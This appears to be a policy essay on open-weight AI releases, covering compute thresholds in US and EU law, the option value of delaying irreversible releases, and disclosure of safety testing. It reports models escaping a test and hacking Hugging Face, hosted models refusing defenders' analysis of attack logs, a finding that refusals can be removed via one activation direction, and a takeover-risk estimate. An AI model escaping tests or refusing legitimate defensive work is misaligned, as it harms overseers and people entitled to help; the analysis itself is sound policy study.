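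The main difference may come later, through rulemaking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York Department of Financial Services' broad authority to write rules under the Act, which might allow it to ask for more detail about how developers test open models.

California may also tighten its approach. In August 2026, after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The state has since enacted AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a framework for auditing AI that includes independent verification organisations (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). These organisations could in principle check the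 unpublished thresholds that METR could not see.

Congress could override much of this, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act went to committee in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its sponsors propose penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and emergency orders against developers when there is an imminent risk of catastrophe (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A power to block a model would matter most for open weights if the government could use it before release. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with these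 questions.

### Which open models do the thresholds cover?

The same rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a rough training total for open models. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for each token, and only those count. If Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

This estimate is just above the EU threshold and about a ninth of California's. The EU result is uncertain because Thinking Machines does not say in Inkling's model card how many tokens it trained the model on. If it used fewer than about 41 trillion, the estimate would fall below 10^25, although any training that the formula leaves out would raise it. The California result is much more certain because the estimate is so far below that threshold.

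For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI gives the training time, 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the estimate is

2.1 million × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 3 × 10^24

or less than a third of the EU threshold. Even at the full theoretical speed, the total would be only about 7.6 × 10^24.

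The model's size points the same way. It uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, so it would have needed about 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, and OpenAI says only that it used "trillions". The same calculation shows how much data some other open models would need:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens to reach 10^25 (EU) | Tokens to reach 10^26 (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
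| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 330 trillion | 3,300 trillion |
| Inkling | 41 billion | 41 trillion | 410 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | 40 trillion | 400 trillion |

A long run of reinforcement learning after pretraining could take a model over a threshold with much less data than this. But many large open models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which keeps their training compute low. California's law may therefore apply to few of them, even when the developer is one of the industry's biggest companies.

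OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the best-documented adversarial fine-tuning test of an open model, and none of these thresholds would have required OpenAI to run it or publish the results. California enacted SB 53 after OpenAI released the model, and the law would not cover the model even now. OpenAI chose to publish the results, but another company could release a similar model with no catastrophic-risk summary unless the Commission specifically designated the model as having systemic risk.

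OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High, but it could be reasonably confident of that only after running the tests. This weakens the argument that the thresholds worked as intended when they left gpt-oss out of a law aimed at the most dangerous models. Training compute is also a poor guide to specific skills, as Moonshot's comparison of the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed.

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model, taking into account the views of the open-source community and others. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A compute threshold meets the first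 criterion fairly well. A threshold based on dangerous capability would match the risk more closely, but a developer could not know whether a model crossed it until after training and proper testing.

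## Why does irreversibility make the decision weightier once it must be disclosed?

A developer that misjudges an open-weight model can later correct what it said about the model, but it can't take the model back. Irreversibility alone is a reason to demand more evidence before release, because the developer can't act on anything it learns after publishing the weights. Compulsory disclosure adds a dated public claim about the model's danger, which outsiders can test for as long as copies exist. Having to disclose might make developers test more carefully, but there is little evidence of this so far, and some incentives discourage careful testing.

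*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the problem an "irreversibility dilemma" and argues that it makes every step before release more important. In the 1970s, economists studying the development of wild land found a way to calculate how much importance irreversibility adds.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can preserve a forest or clear it for farming. If it preserves the forest this year, it can still clear it next year, but if it clears the forest now, it can't get it back. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year showed that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out a disadvantage of clearing the forest. The government may later learn that the forest is more valuable than it thought, when it is too late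 to act on that knowledge.

Economists call this cost option value, or quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains it with two periods. Someone who ignores future learning chooses now between A and B for the second period, based on which has the better average result. Someone who waits to learn the truth can choose whichever turns out to be better. The option value is the difference:

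option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

Here E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The difference is never negative, because better information can't make the best choice worse on average. It applies even to a decision-maker who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about averages.

Irreversibility creates this value only if further information may arrive. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay otherwise gains nothing. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) stresses that even a positive option value is one cost among others, so an irreversible action can still be the right one.

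### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a new model that people can use for two periods. Open release is worth 1 per period to society, and hosting is worth 0.6 because some people can't use a hosted service or need to modify the model. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and if it is, it causes harm worth 3 in every period when it is open. After the first period, the developer learns whether the model is dangerous.

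| Choice | Total if safe | Total if dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at once, irreversibly | 2 | −4 | 1.4 |
| Host in both periods | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Host first, then decide | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.56 |
| Open at once, if the developer could undo it | 2 | −1.4 | 1.66 |

If the developer considers only the first two choices, it should open the model, because 1.4 is more than 1.2. Hosting first is better than either. It gives up 0.4 in the first period but lets the developer keep the weights private if the model turns out to be dangerous.

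The last row shows that irreversibility changes the best choice. If the developer could withdraw the weights after the first period, releasing them immediately would be best, even with the same 10% risk.

In the second period, a developer that knows the truth averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. One that doesn't know would open the model and average 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7. The difference, 0.26, is the option value given by the formula. The developer would gain the same amount from being able to undo an open release (1.66 − 1.4).

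The possibility of learning also lowers the chance of danger below which a developer should open at once, from about 13% to about 7%. This gives some support to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3. The framework recommends counting an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower capability level than a hosted one. Its main reason is that open release exposes a model to more kinds of user with fewer controls. Option value is a separate reason that would apply even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

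### When waiting is the wrong choice

Small changes to the example can make releasing the weights immediately the better choice. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption | In the example | Opening at once is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Value of hosting per period | 0.6 | below about 0.45 |
| Chance of learning the truth by waiting | 100% | below about 38% |
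| Chance that a rival opens an equally dangerous model after the first period | 0% | above about 62% |

The first row concerns the benefits lost through delay. If hosting serves few of the people who would benefit, waiting loses much of the model's value, and withholding the model entirely loses more.

The second row is probably the weakest part of the case for waiting. A real developer never learns the whole truth after one period, but it can learn more if it uses the time for better fine-tuning tests, outside review or laboratory studies. Fisher and Hanemann make a similar point about land, where knowledge usually comes from a research programme rather than waiting.

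Sometimes the only way to learn something is to act. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. This strengthens the case for some development, though not necessarily for all of it, since a few exploratory wells may be enough. An AI developer can't run a similar test by publishing a few of a model's weights, though it can publish a smaller model and see what people do with it. If publishing the main model is the only way to learn that it is dangerous, the developer can apply that knowledge only to later models.

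The third row covers competition. If a rival will publish an equally dangerous model anyway, waiting delays the harm only briefly. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer at the frontier might therefore gain several months by waiting, while one whose model is no better than existing open ones might gain nothing.

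Waiting also delays some people more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares sophisticated attackers, who may be able to steal a model or train their own, with ordinary defenders, who mostly can't. In its main example, attackers take an average of about 1.05 years to get an adequate substitute, and defenders about 1.43 years. After one year, about 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute, so open release would give the ability to a larger share of defenders than of these attackers. But open release would also help opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get the ability.

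Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31.3%, continued hosting in 18.3%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the arguments, so these percentages aren't probabilities. Continued hosting was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower input ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. The results don't establish which policy is right, but they show that the claim that waiting buys time is incomplete until someone specifies who has to wait and what defenders do in the meantime.

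### What researchers and defenders lose by waiting

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming that happens in the meantime may also be permanent. For AI, the equivalent would be safety research that comes too late to help with more powerful systems.

Open models have helped this research. Thinking Machines credits direct access to weights for the discovery that refusal training is shallow. Researchers found they could remove refusals by changing a single direction in a model's internal activity, and that the training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. OpenAI has also fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that check text against a safety policy.

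When Hugging Face responded to the July 2026 intrusion, its staff wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried leading hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model running on their own machines, which also kept sensitive records inside the company. The incident shows that a safeguard against attackers can obstruct defenders during a real emergency, though it does not show how often hosted models do so because, as Commey notes, nobody compared the models under matched conditions.

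Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, goes further and argues that these benefits could outweigh a very large number of deaths. Greenblatt guesses that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-safeguarded hosted models had this ability. Most of the expected deaths come from an added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt puts at somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. However, 100,000 deaths a year would imply about 0.3 points if each such pandemic killed 30 million people.

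Greenblatt still thinks releasing these models would probably do more good than harm, because it would speed up safety research and make the public more aware of AI. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could save more lives than the releases would take. Someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely, or that open models do little to prevent it, should reach the opposite conclusion. Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases, and expects them to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and spread on their own.

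Some of these benefits don't require a developer to publish its newest model. Greenblatt accepts that open weights would matter much less if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, and Hugging Face used a model that was already public. A developer that waits should therefore count as lost only the research and defensive work that existing open models and special access can't support.

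### What OpenAI said when it delayed gpt-oss

OpenAI gave irreversibility as a reason for delaying gpt-oss in July 2025. On July 11, the week before the planned release, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas" (Gizmodo, 2025). He added that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" and that this was new for OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark as saying that the model "can't be deprecated".

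Altman gave no new date, but the delay lasted only 25 days. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports the release on August 5. OpenAI had taken much longer with GPT-2, its previous open language model, publishing the largest version 264 days after announcing GPT-2.

Waiting has option value only if the developer might act on what it learns. The July statement is good evidence that OpenAI understood the asymmetry, but weaker evidence that the delay changed the decision, because Altman did not say what the extra tests were or what result would have stopped the release.

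Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, presented the delay as a sign of how hard it was for OpenAI to keep up with Chinese developers of open models. Two more Chinese open models came out during OpenAI's testing, so withholding gpt-oss in August would have prevented less than withholding it a month earlier.

### A permanent release with a public finding

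OpenAI chose to publish its determination on gpt-oss, but when a law requires a developer to publish its assessment, a finding that the model is below a threshold becomes a fixed record of what the developer believed on that date. The developer can correct the assessment later, but readers can still compare the correction with the original, and the weights remain available.

If the developer of a hosted model discovers a mistake, it can correct both the finding and the model. It can even fix the model before explaining the problem, as software companies often do with security flaws. It can also withdraw the model very quickly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide, according to *How Export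 Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

After an open-weight model is released, the developer can correct its finding about the model but can't withdraw the model itself. If the model turns out to belong in the most dangerous category, the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework can recommend only responses by the wider ecosystem, such as distribution platforms and the people who run the model. Publishing the correction might even do harm, because attackers would learn that a model they can already download is more dangerous than they thought. The developer might then have a safety reason to stay quiet that would be hard to distinguish from embarrassment.

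The timing of disclosure matters for the same reason. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, finds that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead, implicitly reflects the idea of option value. Information that arrives before an irreversible act can still change the decision. California, by contrast, lets a developer publish its summary at the same time as the weights, and the EU code can allow the developer to send regulators the full report after release. These disclosures can help people prepare for the model and judge the developer's next decision, but they come too late for anyone outside the company to use them to stop the release.

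A developer will also struggle to learn that its safety finding was wrong. It can't see what people do with copies of the model, so reports of misuse have to come from victims, police, security companies or the platforms that host modified versions. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework suggests looking for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models, but says these don't fully replace seeing how the model is used. A year without a reported incident is therefore weaker support for an open model's safety finding than for a hosted model's. The framework also recommends that developers report wider uncertainty for open models, since they don't know how well the safeguards will survive further training.

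### Anyone can test the claim

Open weights make a developer's finding unusually easy to check. If a company reports that its model stayed below a threshold after adversarial fine-tuning, any outside team with the money and skill can download the same weights, train them differently and measure the result. With a closed model, outsiders can test only what the provider lets them access, and the provider can change or withdraw the model before they finish. Published weights stay the same, so someone can repeat the test years later with better methods.

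This makes it risky to rely on a careless estimate. If 20 teams examine a model and each has a 10% chance of finding an important method that the developer missed, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

or 88%. (The figure is invented, and the true chance would be lower if the teams used similar methods.) The gold-medal result in the programming olympiad shows how much outsiders can draw out of gpt-oss within about two months.

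Outsiders can check the score more easily than the determination. They need to know the developer's questions, tools and training method to repeat its work exactly. Because OpenAI has kept its biology thresholds private, an outside team could fine-tune gpt-oss, get a much higher biology score, and still be unable to prove that OpenAI had broken its own rule.

Public checks come after release, and anyone who succeeds in making the model more dangerous may be an attacker with no reason to publish the results. These checks can protect people from this model only if the developer expects them and tests more carefully before release.

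### Will disclosure lead to better testing?

Commey's description of a private developer helps to explain what disclosure might change. The developer weighs its profit against only the share of the harm that it has to bear. In the invented example, suppose it receives all the benefits of release but bears only a third of the harm. For the developer, opening at once is worth

2 − 0.1 × 2 × 3 × 1/3 = 1.8

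while hosting first is still worth 1.56. It would open the model, although society would be better off if it waited. It would choose to wait only if it bore at least 73% of the harm.

Disclosure could increase that share, because a specific public finding makes it easier for courts, customers and journalists to hold the developer responsible if the finding turns out to be reckless. The direct legal penalty is probably too small to have this effect alone. California's maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. Damage to the company's reputation could cost it much more.

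But a developer can reduce its exposure by producing less evidence. If it never trains a copy of the model to be dangerous, it has no alarming score to publish. If it sets a very high threshold, it can truthfully report that the model falls below that threshold. And if it says only that the model "met our standards", outsiders have little to check. A law that requires developers to publish results but not to run particular tests can therefore reward developers that avoid testing for danger.

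OpenAI improved its gpt-oss study after outside reviewers examined the method, which is some evidence that scrutiny improves tests. But OpenAI chose to invite those reviewers, and they worked before the release, when their advice could still make a difference. It is stronger evidence that early expert review helps than that compulsory reports do.

Some developers also publish vague findings, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling and Meta did for Muse Spark Open. Disclosure laws can't fully explain this, because companies were vague about their tests long before any law required them to report. California's law may cover few open models, so there has been little chance to observe its effect on them. It is still unclear whether the law will lead to more careful testing or more careful wording.

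A developer would gain less by avoiding a test if disclosure rules required it to state plainly how much it had spent on adversarial fine-tuning, or that it had done none. Having to publish a threshold before testing would also make it harder for the developer to move the threshold after seeing the results. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues that release decisions should depend on concrete, testable criteria.

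If critics attack every company that reports a high score but ignore those that report nothing, companies will learn to report nothing. Greenblatt suggests putting pressure on companies that break their own safety policies, mislead people or run poor evaluations, but would accept a company substantially weakening its policy if it made a clear public case that discussed the real dangers. This approach would reward honesty about a dangerous model but would not make the model less dangerous.

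### How much detail is safe to publish?

Outsiders need detail to judge a fine-tuning test, but some of that detail could help an attacker repeat the dangerous part of the test. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms for this reason. The problem is worse for open models, because a developer can't fix a weakness before describing it. But attackers who have the weights can run their own experiments, so secrecy protects less than it would for a hosted model.

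Much of what outsiders need seems fairly safe to publish. Readers could judge how hard the developer had tried from the threshold, the number of questions, the scores before and after training, the number of attempts, the computing budget, and whether scores were still rising when training stopped. These facts would help attackers little. The training examples, the exact method and the most effective prompts are much more sensitive.

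Commey also wants developers to list the groups that a release affects, estimate how soon each could get a similar ability without the release, and state what new evidence would reopen the decision. Stating what would reopen the decision works well for a hosted model. After an open release, the developer can apply such evidence only to its next model, so publishing what evidence would have stopped the release would be more useful.

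Independent reviewers can examine the sensitive material and report on it publicly. Their report is worth less if the developer controls what they can say, as OpenAI partly did with METR's account of the gpt-oss review. Greenblatt makes a stricter proposal that experts with no conflict of interest should examine the evaluations and be free to comment in public. For an open model, they would need that access before the developer releases the weights, while it can still decide not to.
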